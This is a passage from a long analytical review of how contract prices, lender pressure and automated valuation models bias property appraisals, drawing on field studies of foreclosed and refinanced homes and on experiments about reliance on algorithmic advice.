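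Kazak and colleagues conclude that the effect was evident in every professional group, but they report only one index, for all participants together. Licensed valuers made up 38% of the low group and 54% of the high group. That imbalance can't explain the result, because valuers would have had to price the flat about PLN 450,000 above everyone else. The licensed valuers are also unlikely to have ignored the number. If they had all answered PLN 217,000, the others in the high group would have had to average about PLN 326,000, well above the anchor.

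It is less clear whether experience protects people from anchoring. Kazak and colleagues found no correlation between experience and valuation error, but they counted overvaluing as a positive error and undervaluing as a negative one, and pooled the people shown high and low numbers. If novices missed by 30% in the direction of the number they saw, and veterans by only 10%, the average error in each group would still be near zero as long as similar numbers of people saw the high and low figures. The correlation would then hide the veterans' advantage. Errors did vary more among people with up to five years' experience, but either stronger anchoring or inexperience itself would produce that pattern.

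The description also left out the flat's location, so that respondents who knew a particular market would have no advantage. Location accounts for much of a flat's value, and respondents could reasonably infer a better location from a price of PLN 295,000 than from one of PLN 139,000. That inference may explain part of the 46%, and an appraiser who knew the address would have less need to make it.

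Palm and Bengtsson (2026), in *Anchor effects in appraisals*, ran their experiment during final exams in property valuation at two Swedish universities. They randomly gave students from three programmes (surveying engineering, estate brokerage and property management) a low or high anchor, then had them value a property using comparable sales. The anchor had a significant effect on students with a social science background but not on the engineers. Palm and Bengtsson credit the engineers' training in thinking with models. That may be right, but students choose their programmes, and those who pick engineering may have been harder to sway from the start. As with the two experiments from 1997, a significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in another would not by itself show that the groups differ.

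Knowing about anchoring seems to help less. Palm and Andersson (2021), in *Anchor effects in appraisals*, tested 115 real estate students before their course began to cover behavioural finance and 115 afterwards. The anchoring effect persisted, according to Węgrzyn and Kuta's summary.

An exam gives people a reason to be careful. An appraiser who values land in another state for a researcher has less reason, because they don't visit the land and no lender will rely on the answer. Higher stakes might lead to more checking, although Plous cites experiments in which payment for accuracy did not remove anchoring, and Scott found that arbitrary numbers worsened students' house valuations even when the students were paid for accuracy. In real work, some clients also want a particular value, which could make the effect larger. Loan files are better evidence on this point because they show what appraisers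 did in real sales.

### Why does the number pull?

Plous recounts the classic demonstration, in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on. They then asked for the exact percentage. The median answer was 45% when the wheel stopped at 65 and 25% when it stopped at 10.

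Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people start from the number and adjust too little. They found a similar effect when the starting point was a few seconds of people's own arithmetic. Students who estimated 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The answer is 40,320. Both groups seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result upwards too little. *Reducing Property Appraisal Bias with Decision Support Systems* (Evans, Lausberg and Sui Sang How, 2019), a paper mainly about valuation software, cites research suggesting that people stop adjusting once they reach a plausible answer.

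Appraisers may start from the number they are shown and adjust it only until they reach a value they find plausible. This could explain the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar areas, even if appraisers aren't sensibly weighing information. Suppose an appraiser finds anything from $390,000 to $420,000 plausible in a familiar city, but anything from $350,000 to $460,000 plausible in an unfamiliar one. If the appraiser sees $500,000 and works down to the first plausible value, they will arrive at $420,000 in the familiar city and $460,000 in the unfamiliar one.

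The clearest sign of this among appraisers comes from Diaz and Wolverton's *A Longitudinal Examination of the Appraisal Smoothing Hypothesis* (1998). They asked appraisers from Atlanta to value a hypothetical apartment project in Phoenix, and eight months later to update their values for changes in the market and the property. Other Atlanta appraisers, who had not valued the project before, valued it under the new conditions. The comparison suggested that the first group had adjusted too little from their earlier figures.

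Another explanation is that people who see a number think of evidence that fits it. An appraiser who wonders whether a house could be worth $450,000 may think of its garden and new kitchen, while one who wonders about $350,000 may think of the busy road. Evans and colleagues report a view among psychologists that this happens mainly with numbers people are given, and that people adjust too little mainly from numbers they produce themselves. Gallimore and Wolverton's experiment fits this explanation well, since the price affected the comparables as well as the conclusion. The explanation would also account for agents who sincerely believe they ignored the listing price, because they remember considering the house.

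Or people may treat the number as information, as the best-weight calculation assumes they should. That would explain why appraisers appeared to ignore tax assessments but responded to the agreed price of a comparable. Experts also seem to judge whether a number is credible. The pre-registered experiment *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision in Price* builds on findings that more precise prices sway amateurs more, but a house price as exact as €978,781.63 can backfire with estate agents. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that their students relied on the list price deliberately because they had little idea what the flat was worth, whereas the agents responded to it unconsciously.

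Information can't fully explain the effect, because people sometimes move towards numbers that tell them nothing useful. Plous describes an experiment in which people first considered whether the average temperature in San Francisco was above or below 558 degrees. Such absurd figures swayed their estimates as much as plausible ones did. Węgrzyn and Kuta asked 107 students in Krakow to price a new flat, after telling some of them to write down the last three digits of their phone numbers. They estimate that the digits could shift the price by up to 10.5%. They interpret this as the digits bringing evidence to mind, but nobody had asked the students to consider the digits as a price, so it is hard to see what evidence they would have suggested. Merely having a number in mind may be enough to shift an estimate. The participants were lay people and students, however, and the meta-analysis of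 2,601 effects found less anchoring, or none, when the numbers were random.

More than one process is probably at work, and a blind first estimate would affect each differently. It should help most if appraisers choose evidence to fit the number, provided they settle on their comparable sales before they see the model's figure. If they instead adjust too little from the number they are shown, a blind estimate would make their own figure the starting point, and they might then stay too close to it, as the Atlanta appraisers did. If they simply weigh the model's figure as information, they should reach much the same value whether they see it first or last, and the main benefit of a blind estimate would be a record of their own valuation.

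## What changes when a real appraiser does not know the price?

In an ordinary American home sale, the appraiser knows the contract price. Some foreclosed homes also have a valuation by an appraiser who did not know it. When Fannie Mae took over a house after a foreclosure, it hired a local appraiser to value it before it went on the market. After a buyer agreed to a price and applied for a mortgage, the lender ordered another appraisal from someone who knew that price. Comparing the two appraisals is the closest thing so far to a field test of blind valuation by licensed appraisers, although the price came from a buyer and a seller rather than an algorithm.

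### Two appraisals of the same house

*Contract Price Confirmation Bias* (Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, 2016) made that comparison for 8,533 homes. Each home had both appraisals within six months, between 2012 and 2015, with no repairs or alterations in between. Both appraisers visited the house and reported its features on the same standard form. The sample includes sales that later fell through, because a low appraisal can end a sale and a study of completed loans would miss those cases.

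Appraisers who did not know the price valued the homes at $155,150 on average, and those who did valued them at $161,547. House by house, the informed values were 5.7% higher. The appraisals were 82 days apart on average, and local prices rose by 1.6% in between. Adjusting for that rise reduces the gap to 4.2%, or about $17,000 on a $400,000 house. The informed appraisers also described the homes a little more favourably, and if those descriptions were right, the gap falls to 3.1%. But knowing the price may have led them to describe the homes more favourably, so 4.2% seems the better estimate. The published version, by Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2020), gives a range of 4.2% to 8.3%.

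A gap of 4.2% sounds modest, but it changed the result of the check for nearly half of the homes. Uninformed appraisers reached a value at or above the contract price for 44.7% of homes, and informed appraisers for 92.7%. Exact matches rose from 3.0% to 19.2%. This is the share of homes for which the appraiser's figure was at or above the contract price at each step:

| Step | Appraiser did not know the price | Appraiser knew the price |
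|---|---|---|
| Average price of the comparable sales | 68% | 81% |
| Average after adjustments | 54% | 82% |
| Final value | 45% | 93% |

Foreclosed homes are often among the cheapest in their neighbourhood, so most comparable sales are of better houses that sold for more. Adjustments should therefore lower the figures, and they did for the appraisers who did not know the price. For those who knew it, the adjustments hardly changed the share, and their choice of weights then raised it further.

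The appraisers were not randomly assigned, and they worked for different clients. An appraiser valuing an empty house for an owner that wants to sell may be more cautious than one working for a lender. There is little sign of this, since the uninformed values averaged only 1.0% below the later contract price. However, Fannie Mae used those values to market the homes, so they probably influenced the asking price and therefore the contract price. That would make the uninformed appraisers look more accurate than they were.

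The uninformed values were also more scattered. Of these, 60.6% fell within 10% of the contract price, compared with 84.3% of the informed ones. This doesn't show that the informed appraisers were more accurate, because they had seen the contract price. If the differences follow a bell curve, 60.6% implies a spread of about 12%, wider than the 8% in the earlier examples. A lender that withheld the price should therefore expect about one honest appraisal in five to be more than 10% below it, and many of those sales would be sound.

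The study also compares appraisers who knew the price with different appraisers who did not. It measures how much knowing the price adds to a valuation, but not how an appraiser would respond to learning the price after recording a blind estimate.

### How the price gets into the value

The average prices of the comparable sales were almost the same in both sets of appraisals, at $165,842 and $166,528, but the adjustments differed much more. Uninformed appraisers took off $7,442 on average because the comparables were better than the house, whereas informed appraisers took off only $2,385. The $5,057 difference makes up about four fifths of the $6,397 gap between the average values, though about $700 of it came from adjustments for market changes, which the later date may have justified. The informed appraisers also used fewer comparables, 3.8 on average instead of 6.4. Mayer and Nothaft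 (2022), in *Appraisal overvaluation*, likewise traced bias in appraisals from 2015 and 2016 to comparables worth more than the house and to the way appraisers adjusted their prices.

Weighting moved the average value less, but it often decided whether the value reached the contract price. Suppose a buyer has agreed to pay $411,500 for a house, and the appraiser has already adjusted the prices of three comparable sales:

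| Comparable sale | Adjusted price | Equal weights | Weights that reach the contract price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $392,000 | one third | 10% |
| B | $405,000 | one third | 30% |
| C | $418,000 | one third | 60% |
| **Value of the house** | | **$405,000** | **$411,500** |

The appraiser could defend the last column by noting that C is the nearest of the three. The choice matters to the buyer because the lender bases the loan on the lower of the price and the appraised value. With an 80% loan, the buyer would need another $5,200 in cash if the weights were equal.

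In *The Influence of Contract Prices and Relationships on Collateral Valuation*, Eriksen, Fout and colleagues examined how appraisers weighted comparable sales in 6.5 million purchase appraisals from 2013 to 2017. The unweighted average of the adjusted comparable prices was at or above the contract price in 75% of cases, but the final value was at or above it in 92%, a difference of about 1.1 million appraisals. When the unweighted average was below the contract price, appraisers chose weights that raised the value to the contract price or higher 69% of the time. When the average was already at or above the contract price, they chose weights that took the value below it less than 0.5% of the time.

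Appraisers can have good reasons to weight comparables unequally, and those reasons should apply just as often whether the average is above or below the contract price. But appraisers set a value above the plain average in 16% of cases when the average already met the contract price and in about 90% when it did not, a difference of 73.8 percentage points. The difference was still 72.6 points after Eriksen and colleagues allowed for rounding, each appraiser's habits, and whether the nearest or most similar comparable had an above-average price.

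For the same 6.5 million homes, Fannie Mae's AVM gave values below the contract price in 46% of cases, compared with 8% for the appraisers. Yet the appraisers' values were only 0.4% higher than the AVM's on average. A lender that looked only at that average would think the appraisers and the model closely agreed, and would miss how rarely the appraisers valued a home below its contract price.

### Refinancing, where the number is off limits

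An owner who refinances takes out a new loan on a house they already own, so there is no contract price. The application contains an estimate of the home's value from the owner or the loan officer, but appraiser independence rules forbid anyone to share it with the appraiser. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little (2020), in *AVM versus Appraisal-Based Underwriting in Refinance Mortgages*, studied 9 million refinance appraisals from 2013 to 2017 and found that about 7% matched this estimate exactly. Among about 2 million loans in which the owner took out little or no extra cash, 7.5% did.

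Some of these matches must be coincidences, because people like round numbers. In that group of 2 million, 81% of the first estimates and 65% of the appraisals were multiples of $5,000. By the earlier calculation, rounding to the nearest $5,000 could produce matches up to 6% of the time on a $400,000 house. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little conclude that rounding cannot explain their result. The best support for this is that 3.5% of appraisals matched the first estimate even when it was not a multiple of $5,000, whereas chance should produce about 1% at most. Coincidence may therefore account for a good part of the 7.5%, but not all of it. Recent sale prices known to both the owner and the appraiser do not explain the matches either, because the rate was about the same without recently sold homes.

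The most likely explanation for the remaining matches is that some appraisers learned the number anyway. Matches were more common when the loan was large relative to the home's value and when the first estimate was higher than an AVM's. In these cases, an owner has the most to lose from an independent valuation. However, loans with matching appraisals were no more likely to be approved or to close, and appraisers who matched more often did not get more work.

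Matches were also concentrated among certain appraisers. On a scale where 0 means that every appraiser matched equally often and 1 means that a single appraiser accounted for all the matches, concentration among appraisers with at least ten appraisals was 0.39. About 15% of this group never matched. Chance would create some concentration, since an appraiser who matches 7% of the time has a 48% chance of no matches in ten files. But there is some evidence that appraisers who matched often also did worse work on their other appraisals. Borrowers whose appraiser matched more than 5% of the time had about 17% higher odds of falling 90 days behind within two years, although borrowers whose own appraisal was a match were no more likely to do so. This evidence is fragile, because the effect was smaller and no longer significant when Krivorotov and Lacour-Little set the cut-off at 10%.

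They then tested whether a lender would do better to calculate the loan-to-value ratio from an AVM than from an appraisal. They built models to rank borrowers by their risk of falling behind, and scored the rankings on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model using appraised values scored 0.682 and the one using AVM values scored 0.676. They attribute this practical tie to the AVM's noise roughly offsetting the appraisers' bias. They contrast it with research by Calem and colleagues on purchase loans, where AVM-based ratios predicted default better. One would expect this difference if appraisals lose information when the appraiser knows which number the client hopes to see, although the two studies used different methods.

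A valuation can still be biased when the appraiser does not know the price. Bosshardt, Kedia and Zhang (2025), in *Gender Disparities in Home Appraisals*, analysed 24 million refinance appraisals from 2013 to 2024. Appraisers valued single women's homes 2.4% lower than single men's homes in the same neighbourhood and quarter. The gap persisted in comparisons of appraisals of the same property, and it was smaller when the owner's name was hard to identify as female. Conklin, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Appraisal and Gender*, also found lower values for female owners in loans from 2000 to 2007, but the difference disappeared once they controlled for factors such as the owner's income and the property's age. They point out that the appraiser's judgement matters more in refinancing, where the lender has no sale price to use instead.

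Many refinanced homes no longer get an appraisal. According to the Appraisal Institute, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac waived the appraisal for about half of the no-cash-out refinances they backed in March 2026.

### Evidence, anchoring or pressure?

A contract price is evidence of what a house is worth, because someone has agreed to pay it. Suppose contract prices typically miss the market value by 5% and uninformed appraisals miss it by 10%, with independent errors. If each is weighted by the inverse of its error variance, an appraiser who cared only about accuracy would move 80% of the way from their own estimate to the contract price.

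If the informed appraisers had only given the contract price its proper weight, they would have moved their values part of the way towards it, and those who started below it would have stayed below. The share of values at or above the price would have stayed near 45%, or about 50% after allowing for the rise in local prices. If they had also rounded every value within 1% of the price up to it, the share would have reached about two thirds. The actual share was 93%, and the average value went from 1% below the price to 4% above it.

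Anchoring doesn't easily explain the shift either, because the shift was mainly upwards. A better explanation is that a low value causes trouble that a high one usually doesn't. Even an honest appraiser might recheck the comparables whenever the value comes in low, find a reason to raise it, and never look as hard at a high one.

This limits what we can learn about AVMs from these studies. When the figure comes from a model, no seller is waiting for the reviewer to confirm it. Reviewers may still accept the model's figure because disagreeing takes effort, but that would lower values as often as it raised them. The jump from 45% to 93% is therefore a poor guide to how far appraisers would defer to a model.

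Appraisers have reason to worry about giving low values. Agarwal, Song and Yao (2017), in *Relational Contracts, Reputational Concerns, and Appraiser Behavior*, studied 3.7 million appraisals and the lenders that ordered them. The fee was about $450 whatever the result, so an appraiser's income depended mainly on the number of jobs. One more appraisal below the contract price in a given month was associated with a 3.7% fall in business from the same lender. Lenders also sent less work to appraisers whose values were more than 15% above the contract price. Agarwal and colleagues cite research in which only 15% of sales went ahead at the original price after a low appraisal, while about half went ahead at a lower price.

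Fout, Mota and Rosenblatt (2021), in *When Appraisers Go Low, Contracts Go Lower*, found that a low appraisal sharply raises the chance that the buyer and seller agree on a lower price. An appraiser who avoids low appraisals may keep the lender's business at the buyer's expense.

Appraisers who got at least 85% of their work from one lender gave that lender 25.5% more appraisals exactly at the contract price than other appraisers did, and gave their other clients 18.9% fewer. Anchoring alone would not explain why the same appraisers treated their clients differently. Laziness does not explain the matches well either, because appraisers used more comparables when they matched the contract price exactly than when they appraised above it.

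The study of 6.5 million appraisals found smaller effects. When the plain average of the comparables was too low, appraisers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to reach the contract price for their most frequent lender, 1.9 points more likely for their most frequent loan officer and 2.4 points more likely for their most frequent estate broker. They were 3.3 points less likely to reach it when an appraisal management company, a firm that stands between lender and appraiser, handled the order. These differences are small compared with the 69% of shortfalls that appraisers made up overall, but they measure only the extra pressure from a frequent client. If every client dislikes low values, most of the pressure would be present in all the files and would not show up in the comparison.

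Appraisers' descriptions of comparable sales provide more direct evidence of intent. Appraisers often use the same past sale to value several different houses, and its floor area at the time of that sale should not depend on which house they are valuing. *Attribute (Mis)Reporting and Appraisal Bias*, by Eriksen, Kuang and Zhu, tracked 3.4 million comparables that the same appraiser had used more than once. When the contract price of the house being valued was higher than an AVM's estimate, the appraiser reported the same comparable as 4 square feet smaller on average and in slightly worse condition, which justifies a larger upward adjustment to the comparable's price. When the contract price was more than 10% higher, the reported floor area was almost 9 square feet smaller.

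At the median adjustment of $231 per square foot, 4 square feet is worth only about $900. But the floor area stayed the same for 94% of the comparables, so the average reflects much larger changes in a small minority. The condition ratings are weaker evidence than the floor areas. A contract price above the AVM's estimate may mean that the house has a renovation the model missed, and an appraiser could honestly rate an ordinary comparable lower beside it, but the renovation would not explain recording a smaller floor area for the comparable.

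*Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias* (Eriksen, Kuang and Zhu, 2024), the published version, found that 31.2% of the appraisers who reused comparables had significantly understated a feature of at least one comparable in more than a tenth of their appraisals. Borrowers with small deposits were 9.8% more likely to fall seriously behind on their payments if their appraisal contained inconsistent descriptions.

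Some disagreement between descriptions is unintentional. Across all appraisers, the reports on 3.5 million homes gave consistent condition ratings for only 32.3% of the homes. Teikari and colleagues appear to have mistakenly applied this figure to the foreclosed homes, since the two appraisers of those homes agreed on condition 55.9% of the time.

The 2009 reforms also help separate the effect of pressure on appraisers from the effect of knowing the price. The Home Valuation Code of Conduct barred lenders from influencing appraisers and required them to keep lending staff out of the appraisal process, and Congress wrote similar rules into law the following year. Appraisers still received the contract price. Studies that Krivorotov and Lacour-Little review found modest improvements. In one, Ding and Nakamura found that appraisals under the code were at least 2.1 percentage points more likely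 to come in low. The effect on refinancing may have been larger, as Agarwal and colleagues cite a 20% fall in inflated valuations at large lenders.

According to Eriksen and colleagues, the share of house-purchase appraisals at or above the sale price fell from 98% in 2007 to 94% in 2009, but was back at 96% by 2015. Doerner, Seiler and Suandi's *Disclosure Dilemmas*, a more recent staff paper from the US housing finance regulator, found that appraisals still generally match or exceed the contract price.

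A reform that reduced pressure but left the price in the file changed the share by a few percentage points, whereas the share differed by 48 points between appraisers who had the price and those who did not. This does not mean that knowledge matters more than pressure, because house prices were falling in 2009, the code left some of the pressure in place, and the uninformed appraisers of foreclosed homes had no agreed sale to protect. Knowledge and pressure also work together, because an appraiser who does not know the price cannot aim for it, however strong the motive. This is one reason Eriksen and colleagues suggest withholding the price. The refinance appraisals suggest that a rule against sharing a number would not keep it from every appraiser, particularly when the owner or loan officer wants the appraiser to know it.

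## What happens when the number comes from a model?

Appraisers usually aren't under pressure to match an AVM's figure, as they are with a contract price. If the figure still changes an appraiser's valuation, the likely causes are anchoring, trust in the software and the effort of disagreeing with it. Most experiments on this used lay people, and the best evidence on experts comes from pathology.

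### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked about 3,800 lay people to price apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a statistical model. They ran four experiments online, with different people in each. Participants saw eight facts about every apartment, including its floor area, number of bedrooms and distance from the subway. The model was a linear regression that explained 82% of the variation in prices. Its simplest version used only two of the eight facts:

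predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. One group saw this formula and another saw one that used all eight facts. Two more groups saw the same predictions without the formulas, and a fifth group had no model. Everyone practised on 10 apartments, learning the real price after each, and then priced 12 more. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, rounded to the nearest $100,000, and gave their own estimate.

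On ten ordinary apartments, people with a model were more accurate than people without one. They were still less accurate than the model, so on average they would have done better to copy it.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even if only one person is likely to live there. It valued one of these apartments, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, at $1,190,000, but the apartment had sold for $649,000. People with a model came closer to the real price than the model did, but they were less accurate than people without one. The test statistics imply that the two groups differed by a little over half a standard deviation.

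The researchers invented the other apartment, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula values it at $1,516,000. People who had a model again gave higher prices than people who didn't, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect anchoring was the cause.

People who saw the model's workings stayed closer to its figure for the three-bathroom apartment than people who did not, even though seeing that the model adds $350,000 per bathroom should make this mistake easier to spot. Based on the published test statistics, the gap was about $37,000, or 2.5% of the model's figure. The result for the two-bathroom apartment was less consistent.

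Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula overloaded people with information, so they paid less attention to the apartment. People who could not see the formula also seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout. They guessed that it would predict a lower price than it did, and this guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate, so it may have anchored them lower.

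In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), SHAP explanations, which show how much each feature raised or lowered a prediction, also tended to bring people's estimates of sale prices closer to those of the AI assisting them. A modified type of explanation did not have this effect. A lender that adds a breakdown of the AVM's figure to help reviewers challenge it should therefore check whether they challenge it more often.

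### Did estimating first help?

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants. The results were much the same.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all 12 apartments before they heard that there would be a model. They then went through the apartments again, saw their own first estimate and the model's figure for each, and gave a final estimate. People who saw the model's workings no longer did worse than those who didn't.

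The fourth experiment, with 800 people, went back to showing the model's figure before people gave any estimate, but no longer asked them to guess it. The disadvantage returned, except among people who also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. For the three-bathroom apartment, the test statistics imply these differences:

| Experiment | What people did before their final estimate | How much closer to the model people stayed if they saw its workings (standard deviations) |
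|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guessed the model's figure, then saw it | 0.19 |
| 2 | The same, with prices divided by ten | 0.34 |
| 3 | Priced every apartment themselves, then saw the model's figure | 0.01 |
| 4, no warning | Saw the model's figure | 0.37 |
| 4, with warning | Saw the warning and the model's figure | 0.00 |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that pricing the apartments first may have made people more likely to notice the strange layouts. That is plausible, but the third experiment differed from the first two in more than the order. Participants practised on three apartments instead of ten, and without the model, so they never watched it do well on ordinary apartments and may have trusted it less. They also looked at each apartment twice. At the end, their screen showed their own estimate, whereas participants in the first two experiments saw their guess of the model's figure.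 Any of these changes could have helped. The result suggests that estimating first is useful, but only a randomised comparison of the two orders could test that.

The table also compares people who saw the model's workings with people who didn't. An AVM that shows only a value and a confidence level has no visible workings to distract the reviewer from the house, so estimating first might help that reviewer less than it helped the people who saw a formula.

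Another problem appeared in a pilot for the third experiment, in which people priced one apartment, saw the model's figure for it, revised their estimate and moved on to the next. People who saw the two-feature formula gave first estimates closer to the model's figures, even before seeing those figures. They had probably learned the formula and begun to use it themselves. The researchers had expected first estimates to be the same whichever version of the model people saw.

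Someone who prices the $649,000 apartment with that formula will start at $1,190,000. The model's figure will then seem to confirm the estimate, so comparing the two won't expose the error. An appraiser who reviews the same AVM every day could similarly learn its patterns, such as how much it usually adds for a garage. The model could then influence the appraiser's first estimate even when its figure for that house is hidden. A lender could check for this by tracking whether appraisers' first estimates move closer to the AVM's over the months, especially on houses where the AVM turns out to be wrong.

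### Agreement between reviewers

A model's advice can also bring reviewers' estimates closer together. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) used the same New York data and asked 643 lay people to price a set of apartments, then review their estimates. Those who saw a model's advice during the review changed their estimates more often than those who reviewed them without it. Their final estimates were also more accurate and more consistent with other people's.

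The gain in consistency would have occurred even with a bad model. Suppose appraisers' own estimates of a house have a spread of 8%, and they all move 64% of the way towards the same AVM figure. The spread falls to 2.9% whether the AVM is right or 20% too high. A lender that judges its reviewers by how well they agree would therefore reward them for deferring to the model.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also asked some participants, without showing them a price, to compare pairs of apartments that they had ranked differently from most people. This made their estimates more accurate and consistent, though less so than the model's advice did.

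### Pathologists and an AI that was often wrong

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them pathologists. More than half had over 15 years' experience. Participants estimated what percentage of the cells in images of tissue were tumour cells. This task is closer to valuation than most medical decisions are, because the answer is a number. They judged 20 images without AI, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system, highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

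With the AI, the average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. Rosbach and colleagues then ran a regression of the final estimates on the two earlier ones, which gave a weight of 0.55 to the pathologist's own estimate from two weeks before and 0.44 to the AI's.

The weight of 0.44 makes the AI look almost as influential as the pathologist's own judgement, but it is probably too high. No group judged the images a second time without the AI, and people rarely give the same answer twice. If a pathologist ignored the AI and judged each image afresh, with errors about as large as the AI's, an image with many tumour cells would still tend to get a high first estimate, AI estimate and second estimate. The first two would predict the third equally well, so the regression would give each a weight of nearly 0.5 even though the AI had no influence. Real pathologists probably repeat some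 of their own errors, which would raise the weight on their first estimate and lower the AI's if they ignored it, so a weight as high as 0.44 suggests that the AI probably did have some influence.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often the AI led people to abandon a correct judgement. Some DNA tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that line. In 67 of the 560 assessments, the pathologist's estimate was on the opposite side from the AI's and then moved to the AI's side. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and overturned a correct judgement in 38. Some of these changes may have been ordinary inconsistency rather than responses to the AI.

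The average estimate became more accurate, but the changes towards the AI's estimate that crossed the decision threshold did more harm than good. The same could happen to a lender that caps loans at 80% of a property's value. A reviewer's average error might fall from 8% to 6%, yet the lender could make more bad loans if a larger share of the remaining errors were overvaluations that wrongly put a loan under the cap.

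The 38 cases are 7% of the 560 assessments, and Rosbach and colleagues cite a review that found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields. The 7% figure understates how persuasive a wrong answer is, because the total includes assessments in which the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong. If the pathologist started out right and the AI was wrong in, say, 100 assessments, the pathologist would have switched to the AI's wrong answer in 38% of them. A lender that audits its reviewers should calculate the rate from that narrower group.

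Time pressure seemed to increase reliance on the AI, whose weight rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it. The number of correct judgements overturned was 19 in both conditions. The average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without, but the cases were so few and the errors so varied that the difference could easily be due to chance.

Experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, which helps only when the AI is wrong. In the fitted model, people with over 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with under five, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means copying it. However, only two participants were in the least experienced group. People who had been more confident when working alone also relied on the AI slightly less. Those who were more confident when working with the AI relied on it more, but agreeing with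 it may have made them more confident.

### Does a model pull harder than a person?

Researchers can test whether the source of a number matters by giving people the same advice and changing only who or what it is said to come from. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had 202 lay people guess a person's weight from a photograph. The advice was 163 pounds, and the correct answer was 164. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The results were similar for predictions of how songs would do in the charts and whom people would find attractive.

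People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it too little. In another of their tests, 671 people received advice either from one earlier participant or from an algorithm that drew on the estimates of 314 earlier participants. They gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. If the algorithm averaged the 314 estimates, and nobody had reason to think their own guess was better than anyone else's, all 315 guesses deserved equal weight, so the algorithm should have received 314/315, or more than 0.99.

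Professionals were less receptive to advice than lay people. Logg and colleagues compared 70 people who worked in US national security, many of whom made forecasts in their jobs, with 301 lay people. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from other people, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people who had received the algorithm's advice. That comparison rests on only three events, one of them Britain's formal notice that it was leaving the European Union, and the groups differed in more than expertise. Still, the professionals' low reliance on advice is consistent with the pathology study, in which experience was associated with lower reliance.

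Other research has found algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use algorithms even when they are more accurate than people. Logg and colleagues explain that in the best-known experiments, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in 2015, people turned away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Before that, they either preferred it to a human or had no preference, so the experiments do not contradict the findings on algorithm appreciation.

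Reviewers who use an AVM every day will have seen it make mistakes, which may be why so many of the British estate agents in the Alto poll distrusted theirs. But they remember only the mistakes they noticed. If a reviewer accepts a figure that is 10% too high and the borrower keeps up the payments, the error may never be noticed. Experience could make reviewers wary of the errors they already catch, such as overlooked renovations, but leave them just as trusting about the rest.

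The label made no significant difference in the third New York experiment, where some people believed that the figures came from a "human expert". It had a more complicated effect in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023). In that study, 410 lay people imagined that they owned a house and estimated its value from photographs, a description and comparable sales. They then received a second estimate, always 6% below their own, supposedly from either an online valuation algorithm or an estate agent. Some needed the value to decide whether to sell, while others had to report it on an application for a business loan.

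On the loan application, people gave the algorithm a weight of 0.72 and the agent 0.58. An owner who first estimated $400,000 would have seen a second estimate of $376,000 and, with a weight of 0.72, reported about $382,700. Some participants also learned that 90% of the adviser's estimates came within $5,000 of the sale price. For them, the agent's weight rose to 0.79, while the algorithm's stayed about the same, at 0.70. Aghazadeh and colleagues argue that people under pressure to justify a figure look harder at the adviser and take a 90% success rate as a reminder that the algorithm can fail. The evidence for this is fragile because the interaction that supports it only just reaches the usual threshold for significance.

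All the weights in this experiment were higher than the meta-analysis average of 0.39, perhaps partly because the advice was never far from the participant's own estimate. People tend to give distant advice less weight, so an AVM that was wrong by 30% might not get a weight of 0.72. An error of 6% is harder to notice but still amounts to $24,000 on a $400,000 house.

In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026), 311 students in Osaka forecast share prices and could pay for advice. Those who received an algorithm's forecast moved their own about 80% of the way towards it, and others moved about as far towards the average forecast of certified analysts. Students moved only 57% of the way towards the average forecast of other students. The algorithm was the least accurate of the three sources, yet students offered the most for its advice. In a second experiment, participants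 received repeated, detailed feedback on how much the advice helped them, and they still paid too much for it.

*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) also found no aversion to AI when 349 people in Britain judged whether answers to economics questions were correct. They accepted answers about as often when they thought chatbots had written them as when they thought economists had. They didn't make their own estimates, though, so the experiment provides little evidence about anchoring.

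These experiments suggest that people respond mainly to how competent they think the source is. An algorithm with a good reputation can have as much influence as a human expert, and its reputation may have little to do with its accuracy. There is no clear evidence that a model's figure would influence a valuer more than a respected colleague's would.

### What automation bias adds to anchoring

Unlike anchoring, automation bias depends on what the appraiser expects the system to do, and it can affect the review before the appraiser settles on a value.

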